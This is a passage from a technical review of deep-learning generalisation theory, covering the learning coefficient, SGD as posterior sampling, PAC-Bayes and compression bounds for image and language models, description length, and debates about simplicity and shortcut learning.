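With p = 97 and K = 100, this gives λ = 14,500. Half the number of weights is 14,550, so the rescaling symmetry makes little difference. A solution can have a much smaller λ if many units are switched off or duplicate one another. If only 30 units are distinct, the same formula gives 4,350, provided that nearby solutions form a smooth surface. Around many solutions with spare units, they don't, and the spare units then add to λ.

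Cullen and colleagues report that estimates of λ during training track the onset of generalisation and correlate with how severe grokking is across training settings. The estimates use only the training data, so they are not just another measure of test accuracy.

The theory doesn't explain the delay. The number of examples is fixed, so if both solutions fit the training data equally well, the posterior favours the simpler one throughout training. Cullen and colleagues accept this and treat when the network moves to the simpler solution as a separate question about optimisation.

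The leading-order formula is also less reliable when λ is in the thousands. With all 9,409 sums and a λ of 14,500, the term λ ln n is about 133,000, but the constant that the formula leaves out includes ln Γ(λ + 1), which is about 124,000.

Weight decay is another possible explanation. Other researchers have linked grokking to changes in the size of the weights, and Cullen and colleagues analyse a training objective that includes weight decay. If the generalising solution has smaller weights, the penalty pushes the network towards it whatever the two values of λ are.

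### Does SGD sample from a posterior?

If SGD drew parameter settings from the posterior, the free energy formula would apply to trained networks directly. A calculation near a minimum shows why one might expect this. Suppose the loss is ½Sw² and the gradient varies between examples with variance σ². With step size h and batch size B, each step of SGD multiplies w by 1 − hS and adds a random kick with variance h²σ²/B. The kicks and the shrinking balance when w has a variance of about hσ²/(2BS). A Boltzmann distribution at temperature T gives w a variance of T/S, so SGD behaves like a sampler with

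T = hσ²/(2B).

Cullen and colleagues cite Mandt and colleagues (2017) for the claim that SGD with a constant step size often approximates sampling from a tempered posterior, which is a posterior at a different temperature.

With many parameters, however, σ² differs between directions. For the loss −ln p, if the network matches the true probabilities, the variance of the gradient in each direction equals the curvature there. The S in the formula then cancels, and SGD gives every direction a variance of about h/(2B). For a step size of 0.01, batches of 100 and 50,000 examples, this leads to:

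| Curvature S | Variance under the posterior | Variance under SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000002 | 0.000053 |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

SGD's variance is 26 times too large in the steepest direction and 40 times too small in the shallowest, so no single temperature corrects both errors.

When noise is correlated between parameters, the loss can also fail to determine how probable each setting is, even in a steady state. Suppose the loss is ½(x² + 3y²) and each random kick moves x and y by the same amount. A kick moves the parameters along the diagonal, but y then returns to zero faster than x because the loss is steeper in that direction, so the parameters return by a different path. They keep moving in loops even after their overall distribution has stopped changing, whereas in thermal equilibrium every path is as likely as its reverse. The loss has no term that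 links x and y, so a Boltzmann distribution would make them independent, but here their correlation is 0.87.

SGD can favour degenerate solutions much more strongly than the posterior does. Suppose a model predicts w² for every input and has two training examples, with targets 1 and −1. With squared error, the average loss is ½w⁴ plus a constant, so the best setting is w = 0 and λ is 1/4. Near zero, a step of size 0.1 on the first example multiplies w by about 1.2, and a step on the second multiplies it by about 0.8, so the two together multiply it by about 0.96. After 1,000 steps, w has shrunk by a factor of about 700 million. Starting from 0.1, full-batch gradient descent reaches only about 0.045 in the same number of steps, because the average loss is so flat near zero.

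The penalty on gradient differences that Smith and colleagues derived correctly predicts this shrinkage. In this example it adds hw² to the loss, which rises much faster near zero than w⁴. So SGD can favour degenerate points without sampling from a posterior. The effect's strength depends on how the noise changes near the point, which λ doesn't measure.

SGD's noise fades out at a perfect fit, so SGD stops at one such fit without exploring the others. The volume of a region can therefore affect only how likely SGD is to find it. Smith and colleagues' experiment with shorter steps also counts against explaining SGD's success as sampling from a posterior, as does the fact that SGD is more accurate than random sampling.

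### Does degeneracy cause good generalisation?

The free energy formula is a theorem for Bayesian learning, under certain conditions on the model and the data. For trained networks, there is evidence that estimates of λ change when the network's behaviour changes. Whether degeneracy causes SGD to find solutions that generalise well is still an open question. Hoogland and colleagues say future work should try to establish a causal connection, and Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the claim that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours as a hypothesis.

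Wang and Murfet come closer to a causal test in their own experiments, because they change λ deliberately. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule requires the brackets to be properly nested, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(", for example, satisfies only the second rule.

Wang and Murfet used samples from around each solution to estimate how the λ of each rule would change if a particular training example counted for more. The most influential examples were strings that were almost nested or almost equal in number. They then changed the weights of the examples to raise the λ of one rule relative to the other and trained new networks. The share of networks that learned each rule shifted, and they report that the effects matched their predictions.

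This is better evidence than a correlation across training settings, but reweighting the training examples also changes the gradients. A rule could become more common because SGD now learns it faster, regardless of its λ.

A stricter test would compare the size of the shift with the formula's prediction. If two rules fit n training examples equally well, the posterior odds in favour of the simpler rule, the one with the lower learning coefficient, are about n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference between their learning coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are about 10,000 to 1, so if SGD sampled from the posterior, nearly every network would learn the simpler rule. Both rules would be common among trained networks only if their learning coefficients were almost equal or the constant terms offset the difference.

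## Generalisation bounds made of loss plus complexity

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, and SGD is not one. But a similar sum of loss and complexity appears in generalisation bounds that hold however the network was trained. These bounds guarantee that the error on new data is at most the training error plus a penalty for complexity.

### A prior over functions

The classical bound for a class of N functions treats all of them alike. Suppose instead that, before seeing any data, we give each function h in a countable list a probability P(h), with a total of at most 1. For one function fixed in advance, the chance that its error on new data exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). We can choose a different t for each function, so that this limit equals δ·P(h). The chances then add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function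 in the list satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If every P(h) is 1/N, this is the classical bound. With an uneven prior, a function with a high P(h) has a tight guarantee even if the rest of the class could fit any labels.

Compression supplies a natural prior. If a program can rebuild a network from a file of C bits, we can set P(h) = 2^(−C), so that ln(1/P(h)) is 0.693C. (No file may be the beginning of another, or the probabilities could add up to more than 1. Ensuring this takes a few extra bits.) With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network compressed to 10,000 bits has a gap of at most

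√((6,931 + 3) / 100,000) = 0.26.

For a network of 1,000,000 bits, the bound is 2.63, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous.

The penalty reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits. The smallest network in the random-label experiments on CIFAR-10 had 1.2 million parameters, so it would have to be compressed to 0.12 bits per parameter to reach that size. No compression method can do this while keeping a perfect fit to random labels, because the 50,000 labels contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces them all needs a file of roughly that size or more, which makes its penalty at least about 1.07.

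### Paying for a region instead of a point

With continuous parameters, any exact setting has a prior probability of zero, so its penalty is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this by applying to a distribution Q over parameter settings, from which we draw a setting to make a prediction. Their penalty contains the divergence KL(Q‖P) in place of ln(1/P(h)).

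In the small papaya network, a single setting has a complexity of ln 324 = 5.78 nats, but a distribution spread evenly over the 31 settings that compute "orange or soft" has a complexity of only 2.35 nats. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, explain this reduction in terms of codes. If the sender doesn't mind which of the 31 settings the receiver gets, the choice among them can carry a separate message of length ln 31 = 3.43 nats.

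The simplest PAC-Bayes bound is linear. Let R(w) be the error of setting w on new data and R̂(w) its training error, and fix a positive number β in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (βn) + β/8.

The proof begins with a fixed w, for which the average of e^(βn(R(w) − R̂(w))) over training sets is at most e^(β²n/8). The same upper bound holds if we also average over the prior. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average for the actual training set is at most e^(β²n/8)/δ. The variational identity behind the free energy implies that βn·E_Q[R − R̂] is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of that prior average, which gives the generalisation bound.

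Only two terms in the bound depend on Q, so the best Q minimises βn·E_Q[R̂] + KL(Q‖P). This is the sum that defines the free energy, with β times the training error as the loss. The minimum is therefore at

Q(w) ∝ P(w)·e^(−βnR̂(w)),

which is a Boltzmann distribution with training error as energy and a temperature of 1/(βn).

With K = KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ), the sum of the two penalty terms, K/(βn) and β/8, is smallest at β = √(8K/n), where it equals √(K/(2n)), as in the countable case. When K is much smaller than n, this β is well below 1, so the distribution with the best guarantee is more spread out than it would be at a temperature of 1/n.

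Unlike Bayesian results, the bound holds for any prior that doesn't depend on the training data, even an unrealistic one. A badly chosen prior only makes the guarantee weaker.

### Bounds for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained informative bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They trained fully connected networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. Q started as a bell curve around the trained weights, with a separate width for each weight. The prior was a bell curve around the random starting weights, which is allowed because those weights don't depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy then adjusted the centre and widths of Q by gradient descent to minimise the bound, in effect searching for a large region of good solutions near the one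 SGD had found.

For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, or 0.094 per example. Networks drawn from Q had a training error of 2.8%, and the bound on their error on new data was 16.1%. The square-root formula would have given about 24%, but Dziugaite and Roy used a version that is tighter when training error is low. The bound rose only to 22.3% for a network with 2.4 million parameters. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous. The bounds for true labels are loose, since the randomised networks had a test error of about 3.4%, but they are much lower than the bound for random labels.

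*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used standard compression tools instead, and obtained an error bound of 96.5% on ImageNet, compared with 99.9% error for random guessing. It estimated that if a network had 10% training error and 30% test error, compressing it to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size achieved, would give a sharp bound. The countable-class formula supports this estimate, since it adds a penalty of 26 percentage points to the training error, giving a bound of 36%.

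Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks further by changing how they trained them. They wrote the weights as w = w₀ + Az, where w₀ is the random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and z is a much shorter list of numbers than w. Training changes only z. A random seed reproduces w₀ and A, so the compressed file needs to contain little more than z, with each number rounded to one of a few values. On MNIST, the best bound came from a file of 0.38 KB, or about 3,000 bits. The table gives their bounds on test error in per cent, with 95% confidence.

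| Dataset | Guessing | Prior fixed before training | Network pretrained on another dataset | Prior trained on part of the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | not tested | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column are the lowest but the least useful for explaining generalisation. The researchers trained a network on some of the images, centred the prior on that network, and computed the bound on the remaining images. Lotfi and colleagues found that the divergence then drops almost to zero, because the network has already learned nearly everything from the first set of images. The bound is then essentially a test on held-out images.

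The bounds with a fixed prior are more revealing because they respond to structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed better and had a better bound than a fully connected network with the same 500,000 parameters. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network lost this advantage and its bound became worse than the fully connected network's. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%. Compressed size can therefore reflect differences between architectures that a general preference for simple functions does not explain.

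### Bounds for language models

Language models pose two further problems. The tokens in a document depend on one another, and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) handles the first by treating whole documents as the independent examples, and the second by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over all possible tokens. If the uniform distribution gets a tenth of the weight and there are 50,000 possible tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 18.9 bits, and the mixing raises it by at most about 0.15 bits.

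A highly compressed version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a loss bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The bound for an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size was 70.76, which is too high to be useful. Yet the ordinary model did better on held-out text, with a loss of 4.35 bits per token compared with 10.53 for the compressed model, which often wrote ungrammatical text.

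*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound that counts tokens instead of documents. The difference between the loss on each token and its expected value given the preceding text averages zero, whatever that text is. This is enough to prove an inequality similar to the one for independent examples. With 1.2 trillion tokens of text, the bound allowed a much larger model file, so it could be applied to Meta's existing LLaMA 2 models, with their weights rounded to about two bits each after training.

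| Model | Bound, bits per token | Bound on error in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| 13 billion parameters | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The larger models generally fit the text better but have weaker guarantees because of their size. If the loss can range over 19 bits, the countable-class formula gives a penalty of 1.2 bits for the smallest model and 3.8 bits for the largest.

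These bounds also apply only to new next tokens in contexts from the training text, not to new contexts. If a context has only one plausible continuation, a model can predict the next token by remembering it. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts, such as the start of a sentence, allow many different next tokens, so memory alone wouldn't produce a good bound.

### Why the bounds might improve with scale

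Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, let the amount of text grow with the model. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed amount of computation. With b bits per parameter, the complexity per token is then 𝒞 = 0.693b/20, plus a negligible term. Their bound on the loss, in nats (units of the natural logarithm, each worth 1.44 bits), is

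training loss + 𝒞 ln V + Σ√𝒞 + √(2𝒞) + rounding cost.

V is the number of possible tokens, Σ measures how much the loss varies around the model's own expectation, and the rounding term is the rise in training loss from storing each weight in b bits. For three bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues put the four added terms at about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats. Together they add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of around 2, whereas guessing tokens at random gives a loss of about 11.

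As the models grew, Σ and the penalty from rounding fell, but these affect only the two smallest terms. The other two depend on 𝒞 alone, which stays constant if every parameter takes the same number of bits. A substantial improvement with scale therefore requires larger models to store less information per parameter.

Finzi and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the information in a trained network by imagining a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, both train their networks on it, and they repeat this for each token. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained network. The length of the whole message is the sum of the losses during training. The estimate is this sum minus the length of the text when encoded with the trained network, which is the final loss times the number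 of tokens D.

Fits to training runs suggest that the excess loss after k tokens falls as k^(−0.37). If so, the total excess loss over D tokens grows as D^0.63, and the information per token shrinks. For a Bayesian learner whose excess loss is λ/k, the total would be about λ ln D, which is the complexity term of the free energy. Because D^0.63 grows much faster than ln D, a single fixed λ apparently does not describe language models at this scale, although slow optimisation could account for part of the excess.

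For the Pythia models, this limit on information was looser than the one from counting four bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues expect it to become the tighter of the two at around 20 billion parameters. The argument takes the shape of the loss curve as given, so the "provably" in their title depends on an empirical regularity. They accept that the argument does not explain why the information in the model is low.

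### The compressed network and the trained one

Most of these guarantees apply to a randomised or compressed version of the network rather than the original. The difference in performance was small in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, where the randomised network had a test error of 3.4% and the original 1.8%, but very large for the first GPT-2 bounds. The rounded LLaMA models are closer to practice, since many people run models in rounded form. Extending a guarantee to the original network would require showing that the two networks make similar predictions on new data. One could check this on held-out data, but the same data would give a much tighter guarantee directly.

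Under a numerical bound, a large generalisation gap is very unlikely if a network fits the data well enough and can be compressed far enough. The bound does not explain why training finds compressible networks. In the experiments with w₀ + Az, the researchers forced training to find them.

A large file also does not imply that a network will generalise badly. For example, the incoming weights of a switched-off hidden unit can be incompressible random numbers. These weights add nothing to the complexity term of a PAC-Bayes bound if Q gives them the same distribution as the prior does. The bound can therefore account for degeneracy that a simple file size does not reflect.

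The 2026 bounds of Muta and Imaizumi and of Madhow and Wang measure complexity without compressing the network, but both require millions of examples even in small cases.

### The shortest total code

The minimum description length principle chooses the model that allows the shortest complete message about the data. In a two-part code, the message first specifies a model and then the data, encoded using that model's predictions. An outcome to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the length of the second part is the total loss. The length of the first part measures the model's complexity, and the principle therefore minimises loss plus complexity.

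Suppose the sender and receiver both know the colour and softness of 16 papayas, four of each combination, and the sender wants to tell the receiver which ones are tasty. Sending the labels directly takes 16 bits. As in the free energy example, a papaya is tasty if it is orange or soft, but not both, and each setting assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label it predicts.

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for the labels | Total |
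|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Orange or soft | 3.4 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
| Orange or soft, but not both | 7.3 | 2.4 | 9.8 |

The simpler rule takes fewer bits to state, but its mistakes are so expensive that it is worse than no rule at all.

The model that minimises total description length can differ from the one with the best generalisation bound. When Lotfi and colleagues added the bits needed to store each compressed GPT-2 model to the bits needed to encode its training text, the total was lowest for much larger models than those with the best bounds on classification error.

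### The learning coefficient as a code length

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory of description length from regular to singular models. In its setup, a sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within a small tolerance ε of one on the list. Each entry gets a code whose length is the logarithm of a ratio, the total parameter volume divided by the volume of parameter settings within ε of that entry. Entries with more volume therefore have shorter codes.

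As in the derivation of the free energy, the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, so the code for the model takes about λ ln n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the whole message exceeds the one based on the true distribution by

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n,

plus a term that stays bounded. These are the same complexity terms as in the free energy. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that the model contains the true distribution, and that no outcome's probability comes arbitrarily close to zero.

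They also argue, less formally, that if rounding the weights may raise the loss by at most ε, each of the d parameters should need about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits. To test this, they took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training, and looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, the required precision rose linearly with the estimated local learning coefficient, with an R² of 0.98.

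This is weaker support than the fit suggests. Both quantities rose during training, so anything else that grows during training would also correlate with them. The fits also leave out some checkpoints, and a loss increase of 0.5 is far from the small-ε limit that defines λ.

The rounding argument also has a gap. Suppose the loss is a² and a second parameter b has no effect, so λ is 1/2. For ε = 0.0001, the formula allows a spacing of 0.1 for both parameters. But rounding can move a by 0.05 and raise the loss by 0.0025, which is 25 times the tolerance. A code that used all its bits for a would avoid this, but the experiments used the same spacing for every weight.

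### Simple is not the same as short

A small λ means the parameters need little precision. Daniel Murfet, who led that project, has argued separately that needing little precision is different from having a short program. He considers a machine that reads its program from a tape and may misread each symbol with some small probability. The parameters are these error probabilities, and the correct value of each is zero.

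Suppose one symbol matters and the machine reads it once. If it misreads the symbol with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability ε. The loss, measured as squared error in the output probabilities, is about ε², and the symbol contributes 1/2 to λ. If the program instead has the machine read the symbol three times and take a majority vote, the output is wrong only if at least two readings fail, which has probability about 3ε². The loss is then about 9ε⁴, so the symbol contributes only 1/4 to λ.

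A longer program can therefore have a smaller λ. If a program has 100 symbols that each matter once, and their contributions add up, λ is 50. Suppose 20 extra symbols can protect all 100 by voting, but are not protected themselves. Then λ falls to 100/4 + 20/2 = 35, although the program is 20% longer and slower to run. With enough examples, the posterior would give the longer program a higher probability than the shorter one.

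Nobody knows whether gradient descent also tends to find programs that correct their own errors. Murfet suggests looking at "backup heads" in transformers, which are attention heads that take over when others fail.

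## Why simple solutions should be the right ones, and when they are not

Researchers have explained good generalisation by small weights, smooth functions, short files and low learning coefficients. These are different kinds of simplicity, but the explanation always has the same three premises:

1. Many of the functions that a network can express fit the training data.
2. Training favours the simple ones.
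3. Simple functions predict new data well.

The random-label experiment established the first premise, and most research since has been about the second. Researchers often give no argument for the third. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this leaves a gap in the explanation, and that the word "simplicity" makes it harder to notice.

### No preference suits every task

Suppose someone has tasted three of the four kinds of papaya (orange or green, soft or firm) and wants to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. Whatever she found, exactly two of the rules fit her results, and they make opposite predictions about the fourth kind. Averaged over all 16 rules, every method of guessing is therefore right half the time. Theorists call results like this no-free-lunch theorems.

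A preference that helps with some rules must therefore hurt with others. For example, the small papaya network's preference for "orange or soft" leads to wrong predictions if the true rule is "orange or soft, but not both".

Classical theory also relies on a preference, since someone has to choose the model class. But Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that uniform convergence at least makes a bad choice detectable, because it keeps training error close to error on new data. If the class doesn't suit the task, both will be high. For example, someone who fits a single rectangle to a ring of tasty papayas can see from the training error that it doesn't work. A network that can fit any labels reaches zero training error whether or not its preference suits the task, so its training error can't reveal a bad choice.

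### Simple classes and simple functions

The classical theorems also concern a different kind of simplicity, since their guarantee depends on how few rules there are and not on how complicated each one is. Suppose someone writes down ten extremely jagged rules for papayas before tasting any, and one of them happens to be perfectly right. By the formula for a class of N functions, 53 papayas are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. The number would be the same for ten straight lines.

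The simplicity of a class of functions is easy to confuse with the simplicity of a single function, because there are few short descriptions and so a class of only simple functions is always small. But a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions. The newer explanations rank individual functions, for example by smoothness. Belkin has described choosing the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly as "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that they know of no theorem that connects a single function's smoothness, small norm or short description to good prediction in the way that theorems connect capacity to it.

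They consider two possible exceptions. Bounds based on norms or margins use the trained network's norm to choose a class of functions and then rely on uniform convergence over that class, so their guarantees still apply to classes. Compression bounds give each function its own guarantee, but it is strong only if functions with high prior probability fit the data, which depends on the task.

This reply is correct, but we can still prove, without assuming that the world is simple, that a function will very probably predict well if it has a high enough prior probability and fits enough examples. A prior that favours jagged functions would give them the same guarantee, but they would rarely fit real data. So we don't need to explain why simple functions that fit a large dataset predict well, only why real datasets have simple functions that fit them.

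### Simplicity depends on the language

It also matters what "simple" means. Suppose we replace the small papaya network's input for whether a papaya is orange with one for whether it is "odd", meaning orange or soft but not both. The other input still records whether the papaya is soft. No information is lost, because a papaya is orange exactly when it is odd or soft, but not both.

The network has the same 324 settings, but they now compute different rules. "Orange or soft, but not both" now depends on a single input, so 25 settings compute it instead of 2. The number of settings that compute "all orange ones" falls from 25 to 2. If an orange, firm papaya and a green, soft one are both tasty, 55% of the settings that fit these examples now predict that an orange, soft papaya is tasty too, compared with 94% before.

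Minimum-norm regression has the same problem, since measuring softness in different units changed its prediction. Kolmogorov complexity depends less on the choice of language. Switching programming languages lengthens a function's shortest description by at most the length of a translation program, which is the same for every function. This extra length is negligible for very long descriptions, but a description of a few hundred bits can be shorter than the translation program.

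Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple solutions includes a choice of the language in which simplicity is measured. Someone who claims that functions with a low norm are likely to be right has to say which parametrisation they mean and why they chose it.

### Why real data might suit simple functions

No-free-lunch theorems average over all possible labellings, nearly all of which look random. Goldblum and colleagues (2024), on whose work Wilson builds, argue that real datasets instead have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks are biased towards functions that also have low complexity.

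A rough calculation for MNIST supports the claim about data. Its 60,000 training labels take about 199,000 bits to send directly. Lotfi and colleagues found a 3,000-bit network with a bound of 11.6% on its test error. This bound is always above the training error, so the network gets fewer than 11.6% of the training labels wrong. Someone who already has the images could therefore recover every label from the network and a list of corrections, which together take about 56,000 bits. Fewer than one in 2^140,000 of all possible labellings can be compressed this much. The no-free-lunch average is therefore a poor guide to tasks like MNIST, but the calculation doesn't explain why the labels are so compressible.

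One of the three explanations Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher E. K. Chen, for example, proposes treating simpler propositions as more likely to be laws of nature, and accepts that nothing more basic justifies this principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the assumption too sweeping. They add that using the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple would get the explanation backwards, since that success is what needs explaining.

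Another explanation is that people make datasets simple. Even when a network receives raw pixels, people have decided what to record, which examples to keep and how to sort them into classes, and these choices may leave patterns that a learner can find easily. This explanation works less well for text from the internet, because building those datasets mostly means collecting what people have already written.

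The most modest explanation is that the match between networks and data is specific to each domain. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that real photographs follow very specific statistical patterns, such as power laws and correlations among many pixels at once, and that deep networks are well suited to exploiting them. If the match is specific in this way, there may be no general principle. Researchers would have to find out which preference works in which domain, and it might not always be a preference for simplicity.

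The experiments favour this local explanation, at least for images. Rearranging the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image in the same way adds at most about 8,800 bits to the shortest program for the labels, because the program only has to undo the rearrangement. Yet when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels, their convolutional network lost its advantage over a fully connected one. That advantage depended on how the pixels were arranged, which has little effect on Kolmogorov complexity.

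### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

There is a similar dispute about singular learning theory. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. Whether a Bayesian model favours simple functions depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, and in his view the theory explains little about either. His main example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four. The model is overparameterised and meets the theory's conditions, so Watanabe's results apply to it whether or not it favours simple polynomials.

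An even smaller model shows how a low learning coefficient λ and simplicity can come apart. Let J(x) be some very jagged function with an average square of 1, and let the model have a single parameter b:

f(x) = (1 + b³)·J(x).

At b = −1 the model computes zero everywhere, and at b = 0 it computes J. If the true function is zero, the loss rises as the square of the distance from b = −1, so λ is 1/2. If the true function is J, the loss rises as b⁶, so λ is 1/6. If we tolerate an average squared error of 0.000001, b can vary by 0.1 either side of the jagged solution but only by about 0.0003 either side of the zero solution, so by this measure the jagged function is simpler.

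A commenter on Skalse's post argued that many settings of his polynomial model also compute the zero function, so it is not obvious which polynomial has the lowest λ. Skalse accepts that the example is pathological and that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he objects that the mathematics doesn't show this, so the explanation needs further assumptions.

Liam Carroll, who wrote a series of introductory posts on the theory, faced a blunter criticism from a commenter, who said there was no evidence that SGD reaches solutions with a low λ, or that such solutions are any good. Carroll replied that Watanabe has proved the role of λ in Bayesian generalisation, but that whether SGD behaves similarly is an open question. He added that the theory can already predict why certain phase transitions happen.

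Both sides have a point, because the theorem proves less than the explanation needs. The λ/n law gives the expected excess loss for whatever function is true. In the one-parameter model, it implies faster learning when the true function is jagged than when it is zero. But the law doesn't establish which functions are true in practice. Other defenders of the theory separate two questions: why a model with so many parameters need not overfit, and why neural networks suit natural tasks. They concede that answering the second would require knowing what distinguishes networks from other singular models, and what makes a task "natural".

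*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* suggests stating this gap at the start, perhaps in a table comparing what people want from the theory with its current results. The comment adds that other ways of studying singular models could count as part of the theory even if they don't use the learning coefficient.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* also argues that in models with very many parameters, the theory's approximation can be extremely inaccurate at realistic sample sizes. It points out that the exact result requires exact degeneracy. When the degeneracy is only approximate, the true coefficient λ can be a poor guide to what happens in practice. For example, if the excess loss is w⁴ + 0.001w², the quadratic term eventually dominates as the amount of data grows, so λ is 1/2. But with far fewer than a million examples, the posterior is too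 wide for that term to matter, and it behaves as if λ were 1/4.

### When the simple rule is the wrong one

Some tasks need more complicated functions than networks tend to learn. In *Neural Redshift*, ReLU networks failed to learn a rule about sums whose labels changed too often. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney and colleagues found in a 2025 follow-up that ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but not for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data, and concluded that a simplicity bias is not always useful.

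In other cases, the simple rule works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails elsewhere. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting photographs into water birds and land birds. Most of the water birds in the photographs appear in front of water, so a network can do well by using the background, but it then misclassifies a water bird on land. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Shah and colleagues (2020), cited in that paper, found that a network may ignore a more complex feature even when that feature predicts the labels better.

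Generalisation bounds and the λ/n law concern new examples from the same distribution as the training data, where the background does predict the label, so the bird shortcut doesn't contradict them. It does show that a simple rule isn't always the one people had in mind.

### How much data it takes to give up a shortcut

Marty and colleagues use description length to predict which rule a network will learn. If stating a rule takes C bits and each label then takes ℓ bits on average, N labels cost C + Nℓ in total. A shortcut with a low C is cheapest when N is small, but a more accurate rule eventually repays its higher cost. The switch should come at

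N = (C_complex − C_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex).

The calculation resembles comparing two regions by free energy, except that the complexity penalty stays fixed instead of growing with ln n.

They tested this on the task of judging whether a handwritten digit in an image was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit always determined the label, and its colour agreed with the label three times out of four. Someone who knows only the colour needs 0.81 bits per label, while someone who can read the digits needs none. If the digit rule takes 1,000 more bits to state, the switch from colour to digit should come at about 1,230 images. With a more reliable shortcut, the switch should come later, at about 2,130 images if the colour is right nine times out of ten.

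In another experiment, more data was harmful. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit rule now needed 0.61 bits per label. Each image came from one of two sources, which used opposite colour codes, so colour alone was useless. But a column of pixels at the edge of the image held one of 50 patterns for each source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify which colour code applied and get every label right, including the flipped ones. If memorising the patterns takes 20,000 bits more than the digit rule, the network should stop using the digits at about 33,000 images.

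C is difficult to measure. For each feature, Marty and colleagues made a dataset in which only that feature predicted the label. They estimated C in bits as the total extra loss on new examples before networks had learned the feature, much as Finzi and colleagues estimated the information in a language model. They then trained networks on the full images and tested which feature the networks relied on, for example by shuffling the colours and measuring how far accuracy fell.

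The predicted and observed switches agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. As predicted, networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was less reliable, and took longer to use the edge patterns when there were more of them. The observed switches were gradual, whereas the theory predicts sudden ones because it assumes each rule uses only its own features.

This is strong evidence that the theory captures something about these networks, but the measure of simplicity makes the result less surprising. A feature counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. The experiments therefore show that how quickly networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they use when several are available. They are not independent evidence that networks minimise description length. The networks were also very small, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

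If the account holds more widely, a network learns the intended rule only within a range of dataset sizes. With less data it relies on a shortcut, and with more it exploits details of where the data came from. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data could sometimes make a network more robust, and that pretraining on varied data could make the intended rule simpler for the network to represent, so that it would learn the rule from fewer examples.

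### Equal training loss, different behaviour

Several researchers see a problem for AI safety here. "You Are What You Eat" (Lehalleur and colleagues, 2025), which Wang and Murfet cite, argues that two networks can do equally well in evaluations and still behave differently in new situations. Levine points out that a held-out test drawn from the same distribution as the training data can't reveal the difference.

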